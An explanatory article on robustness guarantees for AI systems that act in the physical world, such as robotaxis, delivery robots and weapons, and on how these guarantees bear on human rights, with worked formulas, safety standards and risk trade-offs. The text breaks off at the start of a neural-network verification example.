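# Robustness guarantees for AI systems that act on physical environments and affect human rights

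## What a robustness guarantee is, and which rights depend on it

Some AI systems act on the physical world. A robotaxi steers and brakes, a delivery robot shares the pavement with pedestrians, an automated insulin pump changes a patient's blood sugar, and a camera system that reports a gun can bring armed police to a street corner. Engineers call these cyber-physical systems, meaning software coupled to a physical process through sensors and actuators (motors, brakes, pumps). Since errors in these systems can injure people, engineers have developed methods for showing in advance that a device will keep behaving acceptably when conditions change. The methods come from control theory, formal verification (mathematical proof about programs and models) and statistics. Human rights lawyers ask who bears the risk, who had a duty to prevent the harm, and what an injured person can do about it.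 Both groups care about guarantees, but an engineer and a pedestrian are likely to understand the word differently.

### The loop of a physical device

All these devices repeat the same cycle, many times a second in a car and every few minutes in an insulin pump. Sensors measure the surroundings, and perception software, usually a neural network, uses the measurements to estimate what is there, such as a pedestrian eight metres ahead, moving left. A planner chooses an action and the actuators carry it out. The action changes the surroundings and the behaviour of the people in them, which the sensors then measure, so an error in one cycle carries into the next. If a car misjudges a cyclist's distance and swerves, a moment later its sensors record other drivers reacting to the swerve.

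A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 illustrates the stages. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A driverless Waymo robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and was travelling at 17 mph. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, stepped between that car and the tall Chevrolet Suburban in front of it, and crossed quickly. The robotaxi braked, struck her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost at once. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph; a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

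According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and cut the car's speed to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If Waymo's account is right, perception and braking both worked, and the weak point was sensing, because the Suburban hid the child. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). This question concerns the planner's choice of 17 mph before the child came into view, so NHTSA could find fault with the approach even if Waymo is right about the braking. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account.

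People were also involved. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

### Robustness against what?

Robustness means that a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs, surroundings or components differ from those used to design and test it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, uses the word in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* for the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions. The opposite is brittleness, which COHUBICOL (2021), a research project on law and computing, describes as a tendency to depart from intended behaviour under disturbance or noise.

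For a single neural network, researchers often write robustness as a formula. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the usual version:

d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here f is the network, x is an input such as a photograph of a stop sign, and d measures how far apart two inputs are. The condition requires f to give the same answer for x and every input x′ within distance ε of x. It holds or fails for each x separately, and no useful classifier can satisfy it for every x, because some inputs always lie next to the boundary between two answers. The choice of d determines which changes the condition covers. A distance that counts changed pixels covers random noise but not fog, a tilted sign or rain on the lens, each of which needs its own distance.

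A device can still be unsafe even if its network is robust in every sense its designers thought of. *Safety* uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve improves safety more, even on a tank with thinner walls. Robustness is like the thicker walls because it makes mistakes rarer but does not determine what happens when one occurs.

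### From a proof about a model to a claim about a street

A guarantee is a falsifiable claim about a device's behaviour that follows, by proof or statistics, from stated assumptions. The clearest account of how the parts fit together comes from Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*. They work with four ingredients: the real system w, the conditions e that it meets in operation, the engineers' model m of the system, and the offline material x behind that model, such as training data and calibration logs. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of the model and its data. An operational guarantee G is a property of the real system in its real surroundings. An assumption A concerns all four at once, and it carries the first over to the second:

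(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and u stands for the combination (w, e, m, x). The formula means that if the model has the property and the assumptions are true of the world, then the real device has the property too. Li and colleagues give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption, meaning that the sensor data in use follow the same statistical pattern as the data engineers used to train and calibrate the device. If an assumption is false, the device may still behave well, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it.

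For example, a car at speed v needs a distance of v·t + v²/(2a) to stop, where t is the delay before the brakes engage and a is the deceleration. If the delay is 0.3 seconds and the deceleration is 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, needs 2.3 + 4.1 = 6.4 metres. An engineer can then prove that the car will stop short of any stationary obstacle it detects at least 6.5 metres ahead. The proof is sound, but it does not cover a child who appears from behind a parked vehicle three metres ahead. To cover her, the engineer would have to lower the speed to about 10.5 mph, at which the car can stop within three metres. Improving the detector would not help, because the assumption that failed is about how far ahead people become visible.

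Manufacturers record many of their assumptions about surroundings in an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they design the device to work. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, includes among these conditions weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. Waymo describes its cars as "Level 4", which means they drive without human help but only inside such limits. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Detecting the edge of the domain is a perception task and can fail like any other. A domain also describes streets only in general terms, so a dry, clear school street at 8:30 in the morning may lie well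 inside it even when a child is hidden behind a Suburban.

### Three strengths of guarantee

The stopping-distance proof is *deterministic*, meaning that it holds for every case in a set. Here the set includes every speed up to 17 mph, every delay up to 0.3 seconds and every deceleration of at least 7. Someone has to choose the limits of this set, and limits wide enough to include black ice may leave the car unable to move at a useful speed.

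A *probabilistic* guarantee allows exceptions but limits how often they occur. Suppose the car's deceleration varies with tyre wear and wet leaves according to a known distribution. The engineer can then prove that the car stops in time with probability at least 0.999. A single failure does not refute this claim, but the bound may not hold if real roads are slicker than the distribution implies.

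Usually nobody knows the distribution, and engineers estimate it from recorded runs. The result is a *statistical* guarantee, with a second layer of uncertainty, because the recorded runs may happen to be unrepresentative. Li and colleagues recommend writing the layers separately:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over what happens on the road (Ω), and the outer one is over the collection of data (D). With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, if the method were repeated many times on fresh data, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce a device that meets its specification on at least 999 runs in 1,000. The 95% describes the method, and nobody can tell from one set of data whether it is among the at most 5% for which the method fails.

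A probabilistic guarantee also allows failures to be concentrated in one group of people. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the people a car encounters, the car could fail with one in ten of them and still have an overall failure rate of one in 1,000.

### What researchers assume, and what they leave out

Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time assurance (checking and correcting a device while it operates), and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand. They labelled each assumption by what it concerns, often with several labels, for 637 labels in all. Modelling assumptions, such as "the vehicle obeys this equation" or "the model is accurate within this range of speeds", made up 53.8% of the labels. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%.

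Assumptions specific to neural networks were even rarer. They belong to the modelling group, and the survey's figures imply that they make up about 4% of all labels, although neural networks are widely used in these devices. Assumptions about human behaviour and technical faults together make up about 2%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of the guarantee labels, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety claims than of those supporting performance claims. Many of the safety and robustness claims held only if the device started from a particular set of states.

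The survey cites a 2021 paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay as a good example of an explicit sensing assumption. The paper's safety proof holds as long as the sensor loses no more than k of any m consecutive measurements, which an engineer can check against a log.

The percentages call for some caution because the coding was manual and the modelling category was broad enough to include some assumptions about sensing. The survey left out research on human interaction with such systems, which must explain part of the shortage of assumptions about people. Page limits may have led researchers to omit other assumptions, and manufacturers may document theirs more carefully in internal records, which the survey did not cover. Still, a typical paper in this sample says a good deal about the equations of motion and little about how often the camera can miss a person before the result no longer holds.

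Assumptions about people fail in practice. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reports an NTSB finding that a Waymo car resumed its trip and passed a stopped school bus, with the bus's arms still extended, after a remote assistance agent answered "No" to a query. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The car's behaviour at that moment depended on a person answering correctly, whatever its software could do by itself. By November 2026 the regulator had opened a recall query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles over school bus safety, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

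### Direct and indirect impact

A direct impact is a change that the device itself makes to the world, as when the Santa Monica car harmed the child by hitting her or when an insulin pump gives a wrong dose. An indirect impact comes about through other people, institutions or systems that respond to the device. For example, if a camera system mistakes an umbrella for a rifle, the officers who respond may use force against someone.

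Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes testing causation by asking whether the harm, in its concrete form, would have occurred without the malfunction. One of its examples of an indirect cause is a system that misreads a medical image and leads a physician to choose the wrong treatment. But the Commission would exclude incidents that stem from unexpected errors by users, which leaves room for dispute. If a system falsely reports a gun and a police officer overreacts, the manufacturer could call the overreaction an unexpected error, while the person harmed would call it a foreseeable result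 of the report. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, lists the guidance as a draft and gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates from which the rules for high-risk systems apply.

### The rights at stake and who owes what

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe, starts with the rights that a system could harm, then turns to its technical properties and to remedies. Seven rights matter most for devices that act on the physical world.

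| Right | How a device can interfere with it |
|---|---|
| Life | A robotaxi does not brake; a pump delivers a fatal dose |
| Bodily integrity | A delivery robot knocks somebody down |
| Equality | A detector misses one group of pedestrians more often than another |
| Liberty | Police detain a person because of a false alarm |
| Privacy | Drones and cars film people who never agreed to it |
| Accessibility | A robot blocks the kerb ramp that a wheelchair user needs |
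| Effective remedy | The company holds the only sensor log, and the injured person cannot get it |

Most of these rights appear in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Accessibility is set out most fully in the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The right to an effective remedy entitles a person to have a violation of one of the other rights investigated, stopped and redressed.

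States and companies have different duties. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) is the standard text on how these duties are divided. It creates no new law but restates the legal duties that states already have. A state must respect rights in its own conduct, including when its police force runs a camera system. It must also protect people against abuse by others, including companies. This second duty is a standard of conduct. A state breaches international law if the abuse is attributable to it, or if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse, but not merely because a private robotaxi injures someone. A state keeps its obligations when it contracts a service out.

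Vehicle regulation is one way to meet the duty to protect. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human.

Under the United Nations principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, even where national law requires less. This is an expected standard of conduct; legal liability remains a matter for national courts. What a company should do depends on its part in the harm. A robotaxi operator whose car injures a pedestrian has caused the harm and should stop it or prevent it from recurring. A software firm that sells police an alarm it knows to be unreliable contributes to the resulting wrongful stops. It should end its contribution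 and use its influence over the police to reduce any remaining harm. A camera maker that did not contribute to a customer's abusive use of its product should still use whatever leverage it has over that customer. If it has none and cannot gain any, it should consider ending the relationship.

According to a comment in the principles, good done elsewhere "does not offset a failure to respect human rights", which bears directly on automated driving. A company may well show that its fleet lowers net risk, the total expected harm to everyone affected. That is a strong reason to allow the fleet on the road, but it does not justify exposing a pedestrian to avoidable danger. Engineers therefore also need safety constraints, which are limits that a device must meet whatever its average performance.

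### Accident, violation, injustice

*Safety* defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that causes harm. A person's rights are violated when someone with an obligation to them fails to meet it. Either can occur without the other. A car whose makers and operators took every reasonable care may still hit someone, and a surveillance drone that works as its makers intended may violate the privacy of a neighbourhood. On the evidence so far, the Santa Monica collision was an accident. Whether anyone failed in a duty to the child depends largely on the answer to the regulator's question about caution.

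Injustice is a broader notion that concerns how a society distributes risk, protection and redress. A pattern can be unjust even if no single event in it breaks a law. COHUBICOL extends robustness to cover decisions that fail to treat individuals with equal respect and concern. Legal reporting rules only partly capture such patterns. The European Commission's draft guidance would require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, as when a biometric system frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. A single wrongful arrest might never be reported to the regulator under that criterion, even though it violates the arrested person's rights.

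A technical failure can become an injustice in three ways. The first is unequal protection, where a device fails more often, or with worse results, for some people than for others, even though its average performance looks good. The second is that other people and institutions act on the failure. For example, a false alarm can lead to a police stop, which creates a record that affects the next decision about the same person. The third is a lack of remedy, where nobody investigates, nobody is held responsible, or the company keeps the evidence. In Santa Monica, federal investigators had the footage from the car's cameras within weeks, but someone knocked down by a delivery robot, or searched by police after a false alarm, may first have to find out which company to ask.

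## Turning rights and hazards into requirements a machine can be held to

A guarantee covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Even if an engineer proves that a delivery robot never hits anyone, the robot may still block a kerb ramp and leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road. Treaties state rights in general terms, but engineers need limits on quantities they can measure. Turning a right into such limits takes several steps, and people can reasonably disagree about each one.

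### From a kerb ramp to a formula

Safety engineers begin with a *hazard*, a potential source of harm, and work out in which situations it becomes dangerous. For example, a robot parked on a ramp is harmless in an empty street, but it blocks a wheelchair user who is waiting in the road to get onto the pavement. The hazard and the situation together make a *hazardous event*, which interferes with her right to accessibility and, if a car comes, endangers her life. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, say engineers should then identify the possible harm, estimate its severity and probability, decide how much risk is acceptable, and write a *safety goal*, a top-level requirement to prevent the event or reduce its effects. For the robot, the goal might be to clear the ramp promptly whenever a wheelchair user comes near.

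"Promptly" and "near" still need numbers. Suppose the developers consult wheelchair users and settle on a safety constraint: whenever a wheelchair user is within 5 metres of the ramp, the robot must get at least 1.5 metres clear of it within 4 seconds. Signal temporal logic, a notation that Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004 for statements about how measurements change over time, turns this into a formula:

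G[0,600] ( w ≤ 5 ⇒ F[0,4] r ≥ 1.5 )

Here w is the distance in metres from the ramp to the nearest wheelchair user, and r is the robot's distance from the ramp. G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". In this case, G covers a 600-second trip and F covers the next 4 seconds.

A trip either satisfies the formula or violates it, but the logic also yields a number for how comfortably it does so, the margin of satisfaction. The condition r ≥ 1.5 has the margin r − 1.5. "At some moment" takes the largest margin in its time window, and "at every moment" takes the smallest. An "if … then" statement holds when the "if" part is false or the "then" part is true, so its margin is the larger of the two. For the whole formula this gives:

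ρ = min over t of max( w(t) − 5, [largest r between t and t + 4] − 1.5 )

Suppose a wheelchair user approaches at one metre per second. The robot stays on the ramp until second 4, then leaves at 0.8 metres per second and stops 2.4 metres away.

| Second | w | r | Largest r in next 4 s | w − 5 | Largest r − 1.5 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | −0.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
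| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | −2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If nothing else happens on the trip, its margin is 0.9 metres. The robot would still have met the constraint if every distance in the log had been wrong by less than 0.9 metres. If it had set off three seconds later, the margin would have been −0.7 metres, a violation. Engineers also use the margin to search for failures in simulation, by varying the scenario to lower the margin until it becomes negative.

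The formula is weaker than the sentence it is meant to express, because it allows a robot to roll off the ramp for an instant and straight back on, as long as it leaves again within four seconds. Replacing r ≥ 1.5 with G[0,10] r ≥ 1.5 fixes this by requiring the robot to stay clear for ten seconds.

The source of w is a more serious problem. If the robot's detector does not recognise the wheelchair user, w never falls below 5 in the log, and the trip gets a large positive margin. A developer who computes margins from the robot's own perception may give high scores to some of the worst trips. The check needs an independent measurement of where people were, for example from a camera above the test site.

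### What counts as safe in three standards

Engineers rarely choose such constraints from scratch. For cars, they work from industry standards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the main standards and shows that they share a vocabulary but differ in what they cover.

| | ISO 26262 (2018) | ISO 21448 (2022) | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Failures and behaviour that the designers did not intend | Gaps in the specification and technical limits, such as sensor range | Anything relevant to an autonomous vehicle as a whole |
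| Safety | Absence of unreasonable risk | The same, for dangers from those gaps and limits | Acceptable risk after mitigation, as the safety case defines it |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | The same | Probability and severity of a loss |
| What counts as harm or loss | Physical injury to people | The same | Also damage to property or the environment, and harm to animals |

The definitions in ISO 26262 would be of little use for the robot on the ramp unless it had malfunctioned and hurt somebody. ISO 21448 would cover a robot whose designers had overlooked ramps, but again only because of the danger of injury. UL 4600 lists the widest range of losses, but being unable to use the pavement is not obviously one of them. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices such as insulin pumps, similarly defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and ties it to the product's intended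 use.

None of these definitions sets a limit on acceptable risk. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". In practice, engineers rate each hazardous event by the severity of the harm, the exposure (how often the situation arises) and the controllability (whether the driver or someone else can still avert the harm). These three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, which sets how strict the engineering must be. According to Salem and colleagues, the standard states neither the acceptance criteria behind these levels nor how much each level must reduce the risk. This approach worked for driver assistance because a human could overrule the system, so human ability served as an implicit benchmark. Controllability is hard to rate for a driverless car because nobody is at the wheel.

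Regulators have partly filled the gap. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which govern the approval of automated vehicles. Both treat the overall risk to occupants and other road users as unreasonable if it is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, but neither defines risk or safety itself. The EU regulation also leaves the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk.

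The benchmark is relative, so some risk may remain if it is low enough. Nolte and colleagues contrast this with absolute definitions of safety, such as a dictionary's "not in danger or at risk", which no car on an open road can satisfy. The wording about "overall" risk is also ambiguous. It could mean one total for everybody, in which case a car could meet the benchmark by protecting its passengers very well and pedestrians rather badly.

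### Net risk, and who bears it

Koopman and Widen imagine automated driving that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and expect some stakeholders to object even though net harm has fallen. In a hypothetical city, 100 people die on the roads each year, 80 of them vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians. The city can replace its human drivers with one of two automated fleets.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
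|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 63 |

Someone who minimises net risk picks Fleet A, but someone who first requires that pedestrian deaths not rise above 20 has to pick Fleet B, even though it results in 13 more deaths a year overall.

Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety to allow for such a requirement. In their proposal, a system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets *all* its safety constraints. A safety constraint is a limit on risk, or on some other aspect of the system, that comes from stakeholders' requirements. Risk covers patterns of losses as well as single losses, and depends on how much the consequences matter to the people concerned. One constraint may cap net risk, while others may limit the risk to any individual or the transfer of risk from one group to another.

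They also drop the usual rule that a safety case applies only to a given operating environment, so the case must cover a car that has left its operational design domain.

Koopman and Widen think single events are too small a unit for judging risk. For example, of 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district's unusually high number of emergency calls probably explains part of the concentration, and most of the reports concerned interference with crews, not injuries. An engineer who rated each incident separately might find nothing unreasonable. In another case, a company programmed its driving system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a recall. Koopman and Widen argue that even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions and so improved net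 safety, people would still regard automated violations of traffic law as an unreasonable risk.

The case for net risk is still strong. In the example, 50 more people die in each year that the city keeps its human drivers instead of Fleet A, and those people are as real as the extra pedestrians. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, name the losses that human drivers cause as a prime motive for deploying quickly. Fleet A also halves the yearly chance of dying on the road for a resident who rides and walks an average amount, so it would be rational for that resident to vote for it out of self-interest. And nobody chose the figure of 20 pedestrian deaths. It results from how people happen to drive today, so a constraint that preserves it may be arbitrary.

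The self-interest argument does not work for people who rarely ride in cars, such as many children, or adults who cannot afford the fares. Fleet A doubles their risk and gives them little in return. Koopman and Widen accept that minimising net harm may suit cases in which money is a morally acceptable remedy, but money does not compensate for a death. Likewise, under the United Nations principles on business, good done elsewhere does not offset a failure to respect rights.

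The numbers are also less certain than the table suggests, because the 50 lives saved are still a forecast when a city has to decide. Koopman and Wagner point out that confirming a fatality rate through road tests would probably take billions of miles, so a fleet that is worse than human drivers may remain a plausible outcome. They argue that a developer should instead deploy on a reasonable, evidence-based expectation of safety, begin with small pilots, monitor near misses and correct their causes before people die. This addresses much of the worry about delay, but it makes pedestrians near a pilot part of the experiment.

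The total number of deaths also depends on which forms of transport are counted. Koopman and Widen note that robotaxis may draw passengers from buses and trains, which are far safer than cars. If enough people switch, deaths across all forms of transport could rise even if robotaxis are safer per mile than human drivers.

The objection that the baseline is arbitrary seems correct, so a constraint needs its own justification. A limit on deaths per kilometre walked, set at the rate careful human drivers would cause, is easier to defend than last year's count. It would also avoid a false alarm if people walked twice as far. A city can still minimise total deaths among the options that meet this limit. The dispute is therefore about whether total deaths should be the only test, and the example suggests they should not, even if 13 more people die as a result. Anyone who rejects the limit because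 of those 13 deaths would have to explain to pedestrians why they should bear the risk instead.

Nolte and colleagues agree that engineers should look beyond physical harm but criticise the new vocabulary. Existing definitions, such as "effect of uncertainty on objectives" in the general risk standard ISO 31000, are already broad enough, and in their view adding the term "loss" mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. They prefer to extend harm to violations of stakeholders' values, including mobility and legality as well as physical wellbeing. The choice affects design because designers can trade values against each other but must meet a constraint regardless of the effect on other values. If every value became a constraint, a car might satisfy them all only by staying parked.

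### What a human rights impact assessment contributes

A human rights impact assessment is one way to find out which constraints the affected people need. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers companies and public bodies a voluntary, general method for assessing AI systems. A team first describes the system, its setting and the people it could affect, and considers "zero questions", such as whether an existing technology would solve the problem better. It may then consult people who could be affected before it assesses the impacts in detail and draws up a plan to reduce them and give access to remedies.

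For each possible impact the team estimates four variables:

- *Scale* is the seriousness of the harm.
- *Scope* is the number of people affected and how long the effects last.
- *Reversibility* is how far it is possible to restore people to the situation they were in before.
- *Probability* is how likely the impact is.

Severity combines scale, scope and reversibility. Car engineers also combine severity with probability, but they use severity to mean the extent of an injury. Under the Council of Europe's method, the team considers each affected group separately, including its level of exposure, which is the proportion of the group that the system harms. In ISO 26262, exposure refers to how often a situation occurs, so an engineer and a human rights lawyer could use the word to mean different things.

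The assessment could change the formula for the kerb ramp. Wheelchair users are a small share of the city's population, but most of those on the robot's route may meet it regularly, so their exposure is high. A short wait on the pavement is a minor and reversible harm, but four seconds in a lane of moving traffic may end in a collision, where the harm is serious and irreversible. The team might keep the four-second limit on quiet streets and, on busy roads, forbid the robot to enter a ramp until its way across is clear.

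The Council of Europe leaves open how to combine the variables. A team may use a calculation, a matrix or a qualitative judgement, and may take account of grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many. When deciding early on whether to build the system at all, the team considers whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It also considers whether the use is incompatible with respect for human rights, a test the system could fail even if it has a net benefit.

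An assessment also has to lead to evidence about the finished device. The method grew out of a 2021 proposal by Leslie and colleagues, which included an assurance case as a final stage for this purpose. The team sets a goal such as accessibility, determines which properties the system needs to achieve it, builds them in and collects evidence that it has done so. For the robot, the property could be the ramp formula, and the evidence could be a set of margins from trials with wheelchair users. The adopted method has four elements, ending with the mitigation plan, and omits the assurance case, so a developer can follow it in full and still lack a measurable requirement.

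The European Union requires some users of AI to assess its impact on fundamental rights. *Article 27* of the AI Act, *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services when they deploy a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Banks and insurers must also assess systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the duty does not extend to safety components in critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic management.

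Many devices that act on the physical world therefore fall outside the list. It does not mention the driving software of a robotaxi, and an insulin pump counts as high-risk, if at all, because it is a medical product. A police force would need an assessment for cameras that identify people by their faces, but it is less clear whether the list covers cameras that only recognise guns.

An organisation that does have the duty must describe:

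- the processes in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the categories of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the human oversight;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 does not itself require anyone to grade severity, scale or reversibility, though the EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template that might require it. The binding assessment is therefore less demanding on this point than the voluntary one.

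The duty has limited influence on design because it falls on the organisation that uses the system, shortly before first use and long after the manufacturer has fixed the safety goals. A hospital or city that wants its findings to become engineering requirements has to write them into the purchase contract or refuse to buy. *AI Omnibus*, by the civil society organisation ECNL, opposes postponing the high-risk rules, including this duty, to December 2027 and warns that providers may rush non-compliant systems to market in the meantime.

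### Requirements without a threshold

Some everyday rules are easy to write as formulas but produce bad behaviour if a car always obeys them. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry, about a car stuck behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbade overtaking, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. Suryana and colleagues propose letting automated vehicles deviate from rules within limits and for good reasons.

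This conflicts with Koopman and Widen's view of the rolling stops, where a maker also had a plausible reason to ignore a rule. A workable constraint might list the exceptions, but somebody has to think of them in advance, and the opinions of a small group of specialists are poor evidence of what cyclists would accept.

Proportionality is harder to specify. Police may use only as much force as a threat justifies, and in war an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The two sides of this comparison have no common unit, and the answer depends on what else the attacker could have done. A fixed limit, such as a maximum of two civilian deaths for each tank destroyed, would be far too permissive in some situations and too strict in others.

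Even a perfect forecast of outcomes may not help protect dignity, since the complaint can be about how someone reached a decision. If a machine restrains a patient without anyone having considered her case, she may have no injury that a formula could record. Engineers can still write constraints around such rights, for example that a device never uses force unless a person approved it within the last ten seconds. A log can prove that someone pressed the approval button, but it is weak evidence that they had the time and information to judge.

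The debate over autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention, tests how far such constraints can go. A working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It would restrict the rest to objects that are military objectives by nature. A tank is one by nature, while a house becomes one only through how soldiers use it, which takes more judgement to establish. Under such a ban, a weapon that targeted people would be illegal however reliable it was, even if it never mistook a civilian for a combatant. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports a joint statement in which the UN secretary general and the ICRC's president called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line. Defenders of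 this position usually argue that only a human being who can understand what a death means may decide to kill someone, even an enemy soldier.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until its target is confirmed. It does not act out of fear or revenge, and it may combine information from more sensors than a person can. If he is right, more civilians would die under a ban on such machines, just as more people would die if safer cars were delayed.

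Opponents reply that a weapon's tested accuracy would not hold in battle, where the enemy deliberately changes what the sensors record and people may surrender in ways the designers never saw. This is a serious objection to deploying such weapons now, but better testing or narrower uses could weaken it. The argument from dignity applies however accurate the weapon is. Its critics observe that nobody considers the individual victim of an artillery shell either, and that a civilian may care more about surviving than about who made the decision. The two sides could agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would wrong the people it killed.

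On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia held that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, and a campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

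The states agreed instead that a group of government experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it will be binding, and the experts are to draft its provisions and recommend a legal form. Three days after the agreement, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should take the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

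## Proving properties of a neural network

The kerb-ramp formula takes the distance to the nearest wheelchair user as given, but on a real robot a neural network must estimate it from camera images. A requirement on the robot therefore leads to requirements on its networks, for example that a detector still reports a wheelchair user when the image is slightly noisy. An engineer can test this on as many noisy images as time allows. Neural network verification means trying to prove it for every image in a set, including untested ones.

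### The question a verifier answers

A verifier is a program that takes a network f, a set D of inputs and a property P of outputs, and tries to decide whether

for every x in D, f(x) has the property P.

For image classifier robustness, D usually contains every version of a photograph in which no colour value changes by more than ε, and P is the requirement that the classifier's answer stays the same. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) put this in a more convenient form by subtracting the score of each wrong class from the score of the correct class. The property holds if none of these differences falls below zero anywhere in D. The task is then to find the lowest value of a function on a set, or at least to prove that it is not negative.

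A verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever it answers "yes", and *complete* if it answers "yes" whenever the property holds. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that searches for a counterexample and answers "yes" if it finds none is complete, but its "yes" is not a proof.

Robustness in this sense does not mean the answer is right. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a photograph and in every slightly altered copy, it is still robust around that photograph. The proof also covers only one photograph and its slightly altered copies, and a car's camera will record different images.

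### Bounding a small network by hand

Most networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here is a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

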